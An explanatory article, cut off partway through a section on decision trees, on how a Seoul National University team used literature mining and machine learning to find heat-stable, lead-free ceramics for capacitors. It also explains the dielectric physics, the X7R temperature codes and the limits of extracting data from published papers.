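# How Seoul National University used machine learning to find lead-free capacitor ceramics that tolerate heat

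## What the Seoul team announced, and how a ceramic capacitor works

In August 2026 a team at Seoul National University announced two new lead-free ceramics for capacitors, the components that store electric charge in nearly every electronic circuit. The team, led by the materials scientist Ho Won Jang, used machine learning to choose which ceramics to make. According to the university's account, *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* (2026), the researchers extracted 1,202 records of measured properties from 448 published papers. They used a model built on those records to narrow about 150 million hypothetical compositions to 37 candidates. They then made two of the 37 in the laboratory, and both stored charge well over a wide range of temperatures. The study appeared in *Nature Communications*. Its first author is the graduate student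 Kwanwoo Song, who worked with Youngmin Kim and Jaehyun Kim. SciTechDaily republished the university's text on 31 August as *AI Searched 150 Million Materials* (2026).

The Seoul ceramics are insulators, placed between two pieces of metal to let as little current through as possible. They are not semiconductors, the materials used in computer chips, though many readers will think of those when SciTechDaily's version opens with the difficulty of finding "a new electronic material".

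### Storing charge between two plates

The simplest capacitor is two metal plates with a gap between them. If you connect the plates to a battery, electrons collect on one plate and drain from the other until the voltage between them matches the battery's. Capacitance is the amount of charge that collects per volt.

An insulator in the gap raises the capacitance. Its charges cannot flow, but the electric field pulls the positive ones slightly toward the negative plate and the negative ones slightly toward the positive plate. This leaves a thin sheet of negative charge on the surface facing the positive plate and a sheet of positive charge on the opposite surface. These sheets cancel part of the field, which lowers the voltage between the plates, so the battery adds more charge until the voltage returns to its original value.

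An insulator in this role is a dielectric. Its dielectric constant, or relative permittivity, is the number of times more charge the capacitor stores with the material between its plates than with a vacuum. Air scores almost exactly 1, most glasses between 4 and 10, and the ceramics in this story a few thousand. As Tohoku University (2026) puts it in a summary of another machine-learning study, a high dielectric constant makes smaller and more efficient components possible. For flat plates the relation is

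C = ε0 · εr · A / d

where C is the capacitance in farads, ε0 is a constant of nature (8.854 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre), εr is the dielectric constant, A is the area of the plates and d is the distance between them.

A ceramic layer with an area of 1 mm² and a thickness of 1 µm (a thousandth of a millimetre) has an area-to-thickness ratio of 10⁻⁶ m² / 10⁻⁶ m, or 1 metre. With a vacuum in place of the ceramic, the capacitance would be 8.854 × 10⁻¹² farads, or about 9 picofarads. One of the new materials has a reported εr of 3,422. So far the only source for that figure is a machine-written summary of the study, so it serves here only as an example of the right size. With that value, the layer's capacitance is 8.854 × 10⁻¹² × 3,422 ≈ 3.03 × 10⁻⁸ farads, or about 30 nanofarads.

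Many circuits need several hundred times that much. A multilayer ceramic capacitor (MLCC) provides it by stacking thin ceramic layers alternately with metal electrodes. Every second electrode connects to a terminal at one end of the chip, and the rest connect to a terminal at the other end. This puts the layers in parallel, so their capacitances add up, and 500 of the layers above would give about 15 microfarads in half a millimetre of ceramic, plus the thickness of the electrodes. Halving the thickness of the layers doubles the capacitance of each one and fits twice as many into the same height, which quadruples the capacitance of the chip if one ignores the electrodes. But at the same voltage, the field in a thinner layer is stronger, so the layer breaks down more easily. A dielectric with a higher εr raises capacitance only in direct proportion to εr, but it does so without strengthening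 the field.

Demand for these capacitors is growing in equipment that runs hot. Samsung Electro-Mechanics (2025), a large manufacturer, describes a shift from smartphones, its traditional market, towards electric vehicles and AI servers. The number of MLCCs on a circuit board in some AI servers should rise from about 1,440 to as many as 10,544, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanul Semiconductor Selected as AI Factory Company*.

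A capacitor also produces some heat of its own. Each time the voltage reverses, the charges inside the dielectric shift back, lagging slightly behind the field. Dielectric loss is the share of the stored energy that turns to heat in each cycle. Engineers measure it by a quantity called tan δ, and the heating power is 2π · f · C · V² · tan δ, where f is the frequency and V the effective voltage. If tan δ is 0.02, the 30-nanofarad layer gives off about 0.4 milliwatts at 100 kilohertz and 1 volt. The stack of 500 gives off almost 0.2 watts from a chip about the size of a grain of sand, so a high dielectric constant is of little use in such a circuit if the loss is also high.

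### Barium titanate and its peak

Most ceramics with dielectric constants in the thousands share a crystal structure, perovskite, with the general formula ABO3. Perovskite oxides are the most widely used capacitor dielectrics, according to *β‑BaCO3 Facilitates a Topochemical Reaction Route for the High-Temperature Synthesis of Perovskite-Type* oxides (2026). The repeating unit is a cube with A ions at its eight corners, one B ion at its centre and an oxygen ion in the middle of each of its six faces. Eight cubes share each corner and two share each face, so each cube has a net total of one A ion, one B ion and three oxygen ions.

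Barium titanate, BaTiO3, is the standard example, with barium on the A site and titanium on the B site. Six oxygens form a cage around the titanium. The large barium ions hold the cage slightly too wide for the titanium, so the titanium has room to move.

Above about 125 °C, the titanium sits, on average, in the middle of its cage. Below that temperature, it settles off-centre by roughly a hundredth of a nanometre, and the cube stretches by about 1% in the same direction. Each cube then has a positive end and a negative end. Neighbouring cubes line up, giving the crystal a built-in electric polarization. A strong enough voltage can reverse the polarization by pushing the titanium ions to the other side of their cages. A material with this property is called a ferroelectric. (The name comes from an analogy with iron magnets; barium titanate contains no iron.) The temperature at which the built-in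 polarization vanishes is called the Curie temperature.

Close to the Curie temperature the centred and off-centre positions have almost the same energy. A weak field is then enough to move the titanium a long way, and the dielectric constant shoots up. On the hot side of the peak it falls again according to the Curie–Weiss law,

εr = K / (T − T0)

where T is the temperature and K and T0 are constants of the material. For barium titanate K is about 150,000 °C, and T0 lies some ten degrees below the Curie temperature. Fifty degrees above T0 the law gives a dielectric constant of 3,000, and a hundred degrees above it 1,500. On the cold side the numbers depend on how the manufacturer prepared the ceramic. A typical room-temperature value lies between 1,500 and 5,000, depending largely on the size of the grains, against something near 10,000 at the peak. There are two smaller bumps as well, near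 5 °C and −90 °C, where the titanium changes the direction in which it leans.

So a capacitor of pure barium titanate could hold several times as much charge at 125 °C as on a cold morning, and a circuit designer cannot rely on a component that varies that much. In *Brief Review of Lead-Free Piezoelectric Ceramics for High-Power Applications*, Lee, Kim and colleagues also identify the low Curie temperature as the main limit on barium titanate in piezoelectric devices, which turn pressure into voltage and back. A lead-based ceramic is still the industrial standard for those devices.

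The university's account includes a graph comparing the two new ceramics with barium titanate. The barium titanate curve changes sharply at around 125 °C, while the other two stay fairly level. But pure barium titanate is a weak baseline, because capacitor makers have long added small amounts of other elements, such as magnesium and the rare earths, which collect in the outer shell of each grain and flatten the curve. A second graph provides a harder test by comparing the new materials with other lead-free dielectrics from the literature on dielectric constant and temperature stability.

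### Flattening the peak

Stability alone is easy to get. Some ceramics have no ferroelectric transition near working temperatures, and their dielectric constants hardly change with temperature, but those constants tend to be in the tens. At εr = 30, the example layer would have a capacitance of about 0.27 nanofarads, less than a hundredth of its capacitance at 3,422. Designers who want both stability and a high constant usually start with a ferroelectric and try to broaden the peak in its dielectric constant.

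The peak in pure barium titanate is sharp because every cube in the crystal is the same, so they all change at nearly the same temperature. Mixing unlike ions on one site removes this uniformity. In sodium bismuth titanate, for instance, half of the A sites hold sodium, with one positive charge, and half hold bismuth, with three. The average charge is two, the same as barium's, but the arrangement is more or less random. One spot a few nanometres across has some extra bismuth and the next has some extra sodium, so each has its own local electric field and becomes polar at its own temperature. The polarization cannot line up over long distances and breaks into nanometre-sized regions. These regions respond most strongly at different temperatures, so their combined response is a low, broad hump.

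Materials that behave this way are called relaxors. Much of the search for lead-free capacitor ceramics focuses on relaxors and related materials. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Moderate Fields, Maximum Potential*, worked on temperature-stable relaxors based on sodium bismuth titanate. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BaTiO3–(Na0.5Bi0.5)TiO3 Ceramic Materials Prepared via Multiple Design Strategies with Improved Energy Storage*, combined that compound with barium titanate.

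How broad does the hump have to be? Researchers often describe the hot side of a relaxor's peak with the formula

εr = εmax / (1 + (T − Tm)² / 2w²)

in which εmax is the height of the peak, Tm its temperature and w a measure of its width. For a rough estimate one can apply it to both sides. Let the capacitor work from −55 °C to 125 °C, and put the peak in the middle, at 35 °C, so that each end of the range is 90 degrees away. With w = 50 °C the dielectric constant at the ends falls to 38% of its maximum. With w = 150 °C it falls only to about 85%. A merely wide peak is therefore not wide enough, and one common way out is a composition with two humps that overlap, so that one rises where the other falls. Broadening usually costs height as well, since the regions no longer all respond at once.

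### What the temperature codes require

The 85% figure matters because the industry states a capacitor's temperature tolerance in a three-character code on the data sheet. The first letter gives the lowest working temperature, the digit gives the highest, and the last letter gives the allowed change in capacitance from its value at 25 °C. X means −55 °C, and R means 15% in either direction.

| Code | Lowest temperature | Highest temperature | Allowed change from the 25 °C value |
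|---|---|---|---|
| X5R | −55 °C | 85 °C | ±15% |
| X6R | −55 °C | 105 °C | ±15% |
| X7R | −55 °C | 125 °C | ±15% |
| X8R | −55 °C | 150 °C | ±15% |

X5R capacitors are common in phones and other consumer goods. Cars generally need X7R, or X8R near an engine or power converter. The codes strictly apply to finished capacitors, but researchers also use them for test pieces by applying the same limits to the dielectric constant. This is reasonable because the area and thickness of a ceramic layer barely change with temperature.

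A ceramic with a dielectric constant of 3,422 at 25 °C counts as X7R only if its dielectric constant stays between about 2,909 (0.85 × 3,422) and 3,935 (1.15 × 3,422) from −55 °C to 125 °C. In the example layer, that means a capacitance between about 26 and 35 nanofarads. Pure barium titanate fails at the hot end because its dielectric constant peaks at almost exactly 125 °C. The codes don't limit dielectric loss, so a ceramic can pass and still run too hot. The Seoul team measured the loss of its two ceramics separately.

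The window also limits how much error is acceptable in a model that predicts dielectric constants. An error of 500 on a value of 3,422 is about 15%, as large as the whole allowance on one side. A model with errors that large could still usefully rank materials by their room-temperature values, but to identify X7R candidates it has to predict accurately how the dielectric constant changes across the full 180-degree range.

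### Why nobody can test every composition

Chemists tune a perovskite by doping it, which means replacing part of one element with another. Small replacements have large effects. Each 1% of barium replaced with strontium lowers the Curie temperature of barium titanate by roughly three degrees, while replacing barium with lead raises it. Other elements broaden the peak, change the loss or make the ceramic easier to fire. Because two dopants together may have an effect that neither has alone, testing them one at a time can miss the best mixtures.

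The number of possible compositions grows quickly as elements are added. If three elements share the A site in steps of 1%, there are 5,151 possible A-site mixtures. If three more share the B site, each A-site mixture can pair with any of 5,151 B-site mixtures, which makes about 26.5 million compositions. A fourth element on the A site brings the total to about 911 million. The Seoul team's 150 million falls between these totals, so seven elements are enough to produce a space of that size.

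Not all of these formulas describe a material that can be made, because some mixtures separate into several compounds or settle into a different crystal structure. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Formability and Cubic Phase in Compositionally Complex ABO3 Perovskites*, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained models on 1,502 compounds from the literature to predict which compositions form a perovskite. They found that this depends largely on the sizes of the ions. Such a filter shortens the list but still leaves far more compositions than a laboratory could test.

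To test each composition, someone has to weigh out the powders, grind them together, heat them until they react, press the product into discs, fire the discs at well over 1,000 °C, add electrodes and measure the dielectric constant as the temperature changes. This takes days, although a laboratory can run several samples at once. At ten compositions a week, testing 150 million would take nearly 290,000 years. In *AI Scanned 150 Million Material Compositions*, a Hebrew-language report of 1 September, Avi Blizovsky (2026) also starts from the point that even a restricted set of elements and crystal structures allows more combinations than anyone can make and test.

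Decades of published experiments cover very little of this search space. In one of the larger efforts to compile them, Murata, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven analysis and visualization of dielectric properties curated from scientific literature*, collected measurements on more than 20,000 samples of many kinds of dielectric materials. Even if all those samples were in the Seoul team's search space, they would cover only about one composition in 7,500. The team's own 1,202 records amount to roughly one for every 125,000 compositions its model had to evaluate.

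## Collecting the training data from 448 papers

The Seoul team took its training examples from measurements that other laboratories had published. It used literature mining, in which software copies measurements from the text, tables and graphs of papers into a single dataset. According to Blizovsky, the team used language models to do this. In *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials*, the university does not name those models, give the accuracy of the extraction, or explain whether each of the 1,202 records is a whole curve or a single point on one.

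Other groups have described this kind of data collection more fully. Murata and colleagues, from the capacitor maker Murata Manufacturing and Japanese research institutes, collected their 20,000 samples largely by hand, with software to help trace graphs. Datta (2026), in *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction*, automated the collection for electro-optic crystals, in which a voltage changes how much light bends.

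### Why papers and not calculations

A computer can calculate the dielectric constant of a crystal from the arrangement of its atoms, without a physical sample. In *High-throughput screening of inorganic compounds*, Petousis, Mrdjenovich and colleagues (2017) used such calculations to search for new dielectric and optical materials. Databases of calculated values can be large, and their entries are easy to compare because one method produced them all.

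For capacitor ceramics, though, the standard calculations miss most of the effect. Murata and colleagues divide the dielectric constant into three parts:

εr = εelectronic + εionic + εdipole

The electronic part comes from electrons shifting around their nuclei, and the ionic part from ions shifting against each other. The dipole part comes from built-in polarization turning towards the field. Large-scale calculations cover the electronic and ionic parts, but in a ferroelectric the dipole part is typically much larger than the rest. Calculating it means simulating a big block of crystal as its atoms move at each temperature, which takes too much computing to repeat for thousands of materials.

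Doping adds to the computing time. The repeating unit of pure barium titanate has five atoms, but modeling a dopant on 1% of the B sites requires a block of at least 100 units, or 500 atoms. With density functional theory, the usual method, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so the larger block takes about a million times as long. If the dopant sits at random, more than one block must be calculated. Most calculations therefore treat ordered crystals near absolute zero, according to *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence*. Absolute zero is −273 °C, more than 200 degrees below the cold end of the X7R range.

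A measurement on a real ceramic includes the effects of dipoles, disorder and heat, so no one has to model them. But Murata and colleagues found that the older collections of dielectric measurements give values at only a single temperature, so anyone who wants curves across a range of temperatures has to get them from the original papers.

### Finding papers and tracing their graphs

Murata and colleagues searched Scopus, an index of academic journals, for phrases such as "dielectric property", favoured journals on ceramics and then opened each paper. Only 50–60% contained data they could use. At that rate, the Seoul team would have needed to check some 750 to 900 papers to find 448 with usable data.

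Datta's software ranks papers before anyone reads them. It adds points when a paper mentions the target property or known crystals, and deducts points for terms from neighbouring fields. Even so, most of the papers it found in a first pass did not report the quantity Datta wanted.

A paper's text usually gives the recipe and firing conditions, and a table may list dielectric constants at room temperature. Instruments record the dielectric constant at many temperatures, but authors usually publish those measurements only as a curve plotted against temperature. A search for heat-stable ceramics depends on that curve, so a system that read only text and tables would miss most of the data it needed.

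To turn a curve back into numbers, a person or a program marks two known values on each axis and uses them to convert the positions of points on the curve. Suppose a dielectric constant of 0 lies on pixel row 600 of the image and 5,000 lies on row 100. Each row represents 10 units, so a point on row 258 has a dielectric constant of (600 − 258) × 10 = 3,420. The horizontal axis gives the temperature in the same way.

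PlotExtract, a system that reads graphs with a language model, misplaces points by about 5%, according to the review *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* (2026). If that means 5% of the axis, the error in this example is 250, about half the change X7R allows at a dielectric constant of 3,422. If the program misreads the scale and makes every point 5% too high, the error does no harm, because X7R depends only on the ratio between the hot value and the room-temperature value. An error that grows along the curve does change that ratio, and so does switching to a neighbouring curve partway through.

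Jumps are a danger because many graphs are crowded. The Seoul team's graphs in the university's account show measurements as solid coloured lines, the model's predictions as black dashed lines, and the loss as more curves lower down. A program that read a dashed line as a measurement would add one model's predictions to the next model's training data.

Many papers also plot a separate curve for each measuring frequency. For each sample, Murata and colleagues kept only the curve with the highest frequency below 1 MHz, because leakage currents can distort the reading at low frequencies, and above 1 MHz the dipoles may no longer keep up with the field. When the curves were unlabeled, the team identified them by their order on the plot. The dielectric constant falls as the frequency rises, so the lowest curve has the highest frequency.

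### Turning numbers into records

Next, each curve has to be matched to a composition, and papers rarely print the full formula beside the line. In the Seoul graphs, readers need the caption to learn that the label "SNBTS2" means the material contains 2 mol% tin. Firing temperatures are usually in the methods section, which may cover every sample or only some of them.

Datta's software identifies a paper's subject by counting the names of materials, giving a mention in the title 44 times the weight of one in the body. The title counts for more because a paper on a new crystal may compare it with barium titanate dozens of times. If the highest-scoring material never appears in the opening of the paper, the software holds the paper back until a person has identified its subject. This method suits papers about a single crystal, but ceramics papers often cover a series of materials with slightly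 different amounts of a dopant, so the software has to match the right amount to every curve.

The formulas then have to go into one notation, because the same ceramic can appear as 0.7BaTiO3–0.3(Na0.5Bi0.5)TiO3 or as Ba0.7Na0.15Bi0.15TiO3. Units also have to match. Barium titanate has its peak at about 125 °C, or 398 K, so confusing the two scales moves the peak by 273 degrees. Some papers report loss as ε″ instead of tan δ. Dividing ε″ by the dielectric constant gives tan δ, so an ε″ of 68 in a material with a constant of 3,400 becomes a tan δ of 0.02.

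Duplicates can arise in two ways. A search can return the same paper twice, which Datta's software catches by comparing the papers' identification numbers, or their titles if the numbers are missing. A paper can also quote a value from another paper, and these duplicates are easier to miss. Many papers include an old barium titanate curve for comparison, and if the software copied it each time, one measurement would appear in the database dozens of times. Datta therefore keeps quoted values out of the database until someone has checked them.

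Checking that the positive and negative charges in a formula balance catches further errors. In Na0.5Bi0.5TiO3, the metals contribute 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 4 = 6 positive charges, which matches the six negative charges on three oxygens. If the software loses the "0.5" after bismuth, the metals contribute 7.5, and the formula is clearly wrong. Murata and colleagues went back to the original paper whenever the charges looked odd or a value lay far from the rest. Datta rejects any dielectric constant outside the range from 1 to 200,000 and has a person look at those above 10,000. Limits that wide catch only gross errors. For example, if a program drops the last digit of 3,422, the resulting 342 still passes.

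Comparing papers can catch an error like that. Where at least three records describe the same quantity, Datta computes

z = 0.6745 × (v − median) / MAD

where v is the value to be tested and MAD is the median distance of all the values from their median. Suppose five papers give the dielectric constant of one ceramic as 1,600, 1,700, 1,750, 1,900 and 17,000. The median is 1,750 and the MAD is 150, so z for the last value is about 69, far above Datta's limit of 3.5. Probably someone misplaced a decimal point. Datta does not delete such a value, since it might be a correct but unusual measurement, and instead gives it very little weight in training. The method fails when only one paper has measured a composition, which is likely to be common among ceramics with several dopants.

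### How accurate the extraction is

Researchers score an extraction system against records that people have read from the same papers by hand. Precision is the share of the system's records that are correct. Recall is the share of the hand-read records that the system found. A cautious system can have high precision and low recall, and a careless one the reverse, so many papers combine the two in a single score:

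F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ChatExtract, a system that asks a language model repeated questions about each passage, reached a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 87.7% on one mechanical property, giving an F1 of about 0.89.

*LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* reports F1 scores of roughly 0.82 to 0.97 for recent systems, depending largely on the task. The 0.968 score was for reading tables of catalysts, and the 0.82 was for working out which dopant belongs to which host crystal, which is much closer to what the Seoul team needed. Data is also harder to extract from graphs than from text. In a study of about 9,600 catalyst entries, Sror and colleagues reached an F1 above 99% for text and tables but only 85.8% for figures. Repeated runs of their system agreed about 87% of the time.

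Datta's results are much lower. The system had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.48 on 303 values that a person had read from 16 papers, even after its checks had cut 816 candidate values to 414. Part of the gap comes from stricter scoring, since a record counted only if the value, the material and every other label were right. Datta also chose the 16 papers to cover a range of difficult layouts, and used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, so a newer model might well do better. Strict scoring still suits training data, because a model learns something false from a correct number attached to the wrong ceramic.

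When Datta gave the system images of the pages as well, recall rose from 0.37 to 0.43, but precision fell from 0.46 to 0.38 because the system started to extract numbers from figures that did not contain the coefficient. The Seoul team could hardly avoid reading graphs. It had more to gain from them, because dielectric curves appear there, but there were also more ways to make mistakes.

The strict score is low partly because errors in single fields add up across a record. Suppose each record has four fields, such as the composition, temperature, frequency and dielectric constant, and the software gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 81% of records (0.95⁴) would have no errors, and about 223 of the 1,202 records would have at least one. At 99% accuracy per field, about 47 records would be faulty. Real errors are not independent. A program that misreads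 a sample label may get several fields wrong in one record, which leaves more of the other records correct, or it may get every record from that paper wrong.

The 95% is an assumption, so 223 is not an estimate for the Seoul dataset. Checking a random sample of records would quickly give a real figure. If 81 out of 100 were correct, the true share would probably be within about eight percentage points of 81%.

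### What accurate copying cannot fix

Even a perfect copy of the literature would contain faults, many of them caused by differences in how the samples were fired. Hotter or longer firing changes the size of the grains, and with it the dielectric constant. Two laboratories might therefore make the same formula and report dielectric constants of 2,500 and 3,500. A model that receives only the composition and the measurement temperature has to predict the same value for both. Its best guess is 3,000, which is wrong by 500 each time, however many records it was trained on.

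The obvious remedy is to record the firing conditions and give them to the model. *Supporting information* (chelsey g, 2025) describes models that take processing into account for mixtures of barium titanate and a bismuth compound. Recording the conditions is a lot of extra work, though, and it fails when papers leave them out. The Japanese dataset does not include processing conditions, and *New Database of Materials Accelerates Electronics Innovation* (Asia Research News) mentions them only as possible future work.

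The published data predict dielectric loss, which affects how hot a capacitor runs, less well than the dielectric constant, which affects how much charge it holds. When Murata and colleagues trained models on their full dataset, the models accounted for about 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the dielectric constant but only 82% of the variation in loss. The team had fewer measurements of loss, and it notes that poor firing, weak insulation or a badly calibrated instrument can change the loss considerably.

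Measuring at a different frequency moves the whole curve up or down, and in relaxors it also shifts the peak. Murata and colleagues considered this effect small compared with the differences between compositions. That is reasonable for a survey of 20,000 very different materials, but the X7R window is only 15% either way, and the effect is greatest near a relaxor's peak. It is safer to keep the frequency in each record and use it as a model input.

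If the data come from different measurement methods, a model can also learn the typical difference between them. *Fusing Direct and Indirect Measurements Through Multi‐Fidelity Learning* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) does this for ceramics based on barium titanate that change temperature under a voltage. Direct measurements of that change are scarce, and indirect ones differ from them systematically. The model estimates how closely the two are related and how much they differ, so it can still learn from the indirect measurements.

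Failed samples are harder to deal with because they are missing from the dataset. Suppose a laboratory adds 2, 4 and 6% of a dopant, and the last batch cracks in the furnace. The paper may cover only 2 and 4%, so a model trained on it would have no data on the failure at 6%. A team can partly fill this gap by adding failed samples from its own notebooks, or by using a separate model to predict which compositions form a perovskite at all, as Zhao and Wang did.

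A related bias affects which successful materials are measured across a range of temperatures. In the Japanese dataset, samples measured this way mostly have dielectric constants above 100. Murata and colleagues suggest that many are ferroelectrics or close relatives, whose peaks give researchers a reason to measure the whole curve. Materials with a low and steady constant more often have a value at only one temperature. Training on curves therefore gives a model plenty of examples of peaks but rather few of the stability it is supposed to find.

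Finally, records from the same paper are often near-copies of each other. The Seoul dataset has about 2.7 records per paper, and many papers vary one dopant in small steps. A rough formula for the number of independent records is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of records, m is the number per paper, and ρ measures how alike records from one paper are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.8, the 1,202 records are worth about 510 independent ones. Other datasets are far more lopsided. The one in *Experimental-data-driven thermal conductivity prediction and inverse composition design for alloys* has 6,259 measurements from just 29 papers, and by the same formula they are worth about 36.

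The formula slightly undervalues series of samples. Ceramics from one laboratory have usually been fired in the same furnace and measured with the same instrument, so the differences between them show the effect of the dopant more clearly than comparisons between laboratories do. But these series can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If the ceramic with 1% of a dopant is in the training data and the one with 2% is in the test data, the model can score well by giving nearly the same answer for both. To avoid this, a team has to keep all the records from one paper together when it splits the data into training and test sets.

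## Predicting the dielectric constant from composition and temperature

A model cannot calculate with a formula such as Ba0.7Na0.15Bi0.15TiO3, so the Seoul team first converted each composition in its dataset into a row of descriptors, which are numbers such as the average ionic radius that can be calculated from the formula alone. Grain size would also be a useful input, but it is unknown until a ceramic is made, and the team wanted predictions for about 150 million ceramics that had not been made.

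*AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* describes the model only in outline. A machine-written summary of the study mentions 22 descriptors and an ensemble of 30 models, but the university's account confirms neither number. It does not list the descriptors, name the type of model, report errors on test data or explain how the team split its records between training and testing. Similar studies show how researchers usually make these choices and how much the choices affect the results.

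### From a formula to a row of numbers

Liu, Hao and colleagues started with a typical list of descriptors in *Interpretable machine learning-assisted discovery of BaTiO3-based ceramics with enhanced dielectric constant*. It included atomic number, mass, volume and density for both the A site and the B site. When several elements share a site, the simplest descriptor is an average weighted by their amounts.

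Descriptors let a model apply what it has learned about one element to another. If the input were the percentage of tin and no training record contained tin, that column would be all zeros and the model could learn nothing from it. If the inputs are charge and radius instead, tin looks much like zirconium, which has the same charge and a radius about 4% larger, so the zirconium records help the model make predictions for tin. However, the two ions have different outer electrons, and a model given only charge and radius will miss any effect of that difference. *Cross-material physics-informed machine learning framework for optimizing nanofiller loading in epoxy nanocomposites* uses the same approach for plastics filled with tiny particles, replacing the name of each filler with its dielectric constant so that the model can be extended to other fillers.

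Averages hide disorder, though. An equal mixture of barium and calcium has an average radius within 3% of strontium's, but one crystal has two kinds of ion on the A site and the other has only one. That matters here because the disorder is what broadens a relaxor's peak. One remedy is to add a descriptor for the spread of a property, such as the variance of the ionic charge:

variance = Σ ci · (qi − qmean)²

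where ci is the share of the site that element i occupies and qi is its charge. Barium titanate scores 0 on the A site. Sodium bismuth titanate, with equal amounts of +1 and +3, scores 1, although its average charge is the same. Ba0.7Na0.15Bi0.15TiO3 scores 0.3.

More descriptors are not always better, because having fewer samples per descriptor makes it easier for a model to find a pattern that exists only by chance. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning with Prediction Uncertainty Quantification for d33*, computed 65 descriptors for 1,113 samples of a lead-free piezoelectric ceramic, or about 17 samples per descriptor. With 22 descriptors and 1,202 records, the Seoul team would have had about 55.

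Liu and colleagues also checked which descriptors their trained model relied on, using SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs. The most important descriptors on both sites were related to polarizability, which is how easily an electric field distorts an ion's electron cloud. This makes physical sense, but SHAP shows how the model uses its inputs, which may differ from what controls the dielectric constant in the crystal. If large ions are also the most polarizable, a model can make nearly the same predictions from either property, and the ranking may depend on which one it happened to use.

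### The tolerance factor

One descriptor specific to perovskites is the Goldschmidt tolerance factor, which compares the size of the A ion with the space available to it. In the ideal cube, the B ion sits at the centre and touches an oxygen in the middle of each face, so the edge of the cube has to be 2(rB + rO). The A ion sits at a corner, half a face diagonal away from the nearest oxygen, and for these two to touch, the edge has to be √2(rA + rO). Dividing the second length by the first gives

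t = (rA + rO) / (√2 · (rB + rO))

where rA, rB and rO are the radii of the A ion, the B ion and oxygen.

For barium titanate, the usual radii are 1.61 ångströms for barium, 0.605 for titanium and 1.40 for oxygen (an ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre). The barium would fit a cube with an edge of 4.26 Å, and the titanium one of 4.01 Å, so t = 3.01 / (1.414 × 2.005) = 1.06. A value above 1 means the A ion is too large for its space, which is why the cage around the titanium is loose. Strontium, at 1.44 Å, gives t = 1.00, and strontium titanate is an undistorted cube at room temperature. When t is below 1, the A ion is too small, and the oxygen cages usually tilt to close the gap around it.

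For a mixture, one can use the average radii. *Local Polarization Unit Engineering Enables Ultrahigh Energy Density*, a study of capacitor ceramics related to sodium bismuth titanate, gives an average of 1.35 Å for equal parts of sodium and bismuth. With titanium on the B site, this average gives t = 0.97.

The same study gives 1.58 Å for equal parts of barium and strontium, whereas the radii used above average 1.53 Å. That difference shifts t by about 0.02. Replacing 2% of the titanium with tin (0.69 Å) lowers t by only about 0.001, so the choice of radii can matter roughly twenty times as much as the dopant. A team therefore has to take all its radii from one table. Even then, the tolerance factor barely distinguishes a ceramic with 1% tin from one with 2%. To predict different curves for the two, a model needs descriptors that change more with tin content, or enough training examples to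 show that small changes in t have large effects.

### What "physics-informed" can mean

The university describes its method as physics-informed machine learning. The Shanghai Institute of Ceramics' *Review Examines Data-Driven Approaches to Functional Ceramics*, which summarizes a survey of more than 200 models, describes ordinary machine learning as working directly from data instead of relying only on predefined physical laws. "Physics-informed" implies that the model also uses some physics, but researchers use the term for quite different things. *Embedding science in AI for inverse materials design* (Lyu, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) lists physical constraints, representations that reflect a mechanism, and models whose structure follows the physics.

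The mildest version is to choose inputs with a physical meaning, such as the tolerance factor. The model can still combine them in any way that fits the data, including ways that break physical laws. The epoxy study uses the term in this sense, and explicitly not to mean mathematical constraints inside the model. Its researchers also used a standard formula for mixtures to calculate dielectric constants at filler concentrations between the measured ones. This gives the model more data to train on, but any errors in the formula carry over into that data.

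A stronger version builds a physical law into the model. *Physics-Based Factorized Machine Learning for Predicting Ionic Dielectric Tensors* (2025), the study that Tohoku University summarised, does this for the ionic part of the dielectric constant. In the textbook formula for that part, each vibration of the crystal contributes in proportion to the square of the charge it moves, divided by the square of its frequency. A model can predict the charge and frequency separately and then combine them using the formula, so it does not have to learn from examples that halving a frequency quadruples that vibration's contribution.

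For a relaxor, a team could build the peak formula from the first section into the model. The model would predict only the peak's height, temperature and width, and the formula would give the rest of the curve. Every predicted curve would be smooth, even with few training examples. But the formula allows only one peak, so the model could not predict the two overlapping peaks that the Seoul team had good reason to look for.

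Building in a formula can also cost accuracy. Ahmad, Qureshi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based thermoelectric materials screening with physical consistency and uncertainty propagation*, studied materials that turn heat into electricity. The standard measure of their quality is

ZT = S² · σ · T / κ

where S is the voltage per degree of temperature difference, σ the electrical conductivity, κ the thermal conductivity and T the absolute temperature. The researchers predicted S, σ and κ separately and then calculated ZT. This was less accurate than predicting ZT directly, although it kept the four quantities consistent with each other. One likely reason is that errors add up: because S is squared, a 10% error in S alone becomes an error of about 20% in ZT.

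Other teams leave the model unchanged and apply physical rules to its output. They might discard any composition whose charges do not balance or whose tolerance factor is outside the range in which perovskites form. Such rules can remove impossible candidates, but they do not make the predictions for the remaining ones more accurate.

The Seoul method reportedly uses descriptors, which suggests that it is at least minimally physics-informed. The caption to one of the university's images mentions a model trained on mined data and "physical knowledge", a phrase that could refer to any of these practices.

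### Adding temperature

The simplest way to predict a curve is to make temperature one more input. Each row of the training table holds the descriptors, a temperature and the dielectric constant measured at that temperature. Researchers can draw a curve for a new composition by keeping the descriptors fixed and running the model at −55 °C, −45 °C and so on up to 125 °C. Ahmad and colleagues handle temperature this way. The dashed prediction curves in the Seoul team's graphs cover a range of temperatures, so its model must either work this way or predict the numbers that define a curve.

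A decision tree can reproduce a peak in the dielectric constant as temperature changes, which a straight-line model cannot do because it adds a fixed amount for each degree. The tree divides the training records with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether t is above 1.02 and whether the temperature is above 110 °C, until each group contains only a few similar records. For a new material, it predicts the average dielectric constant of the group that the material falls into. A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data.

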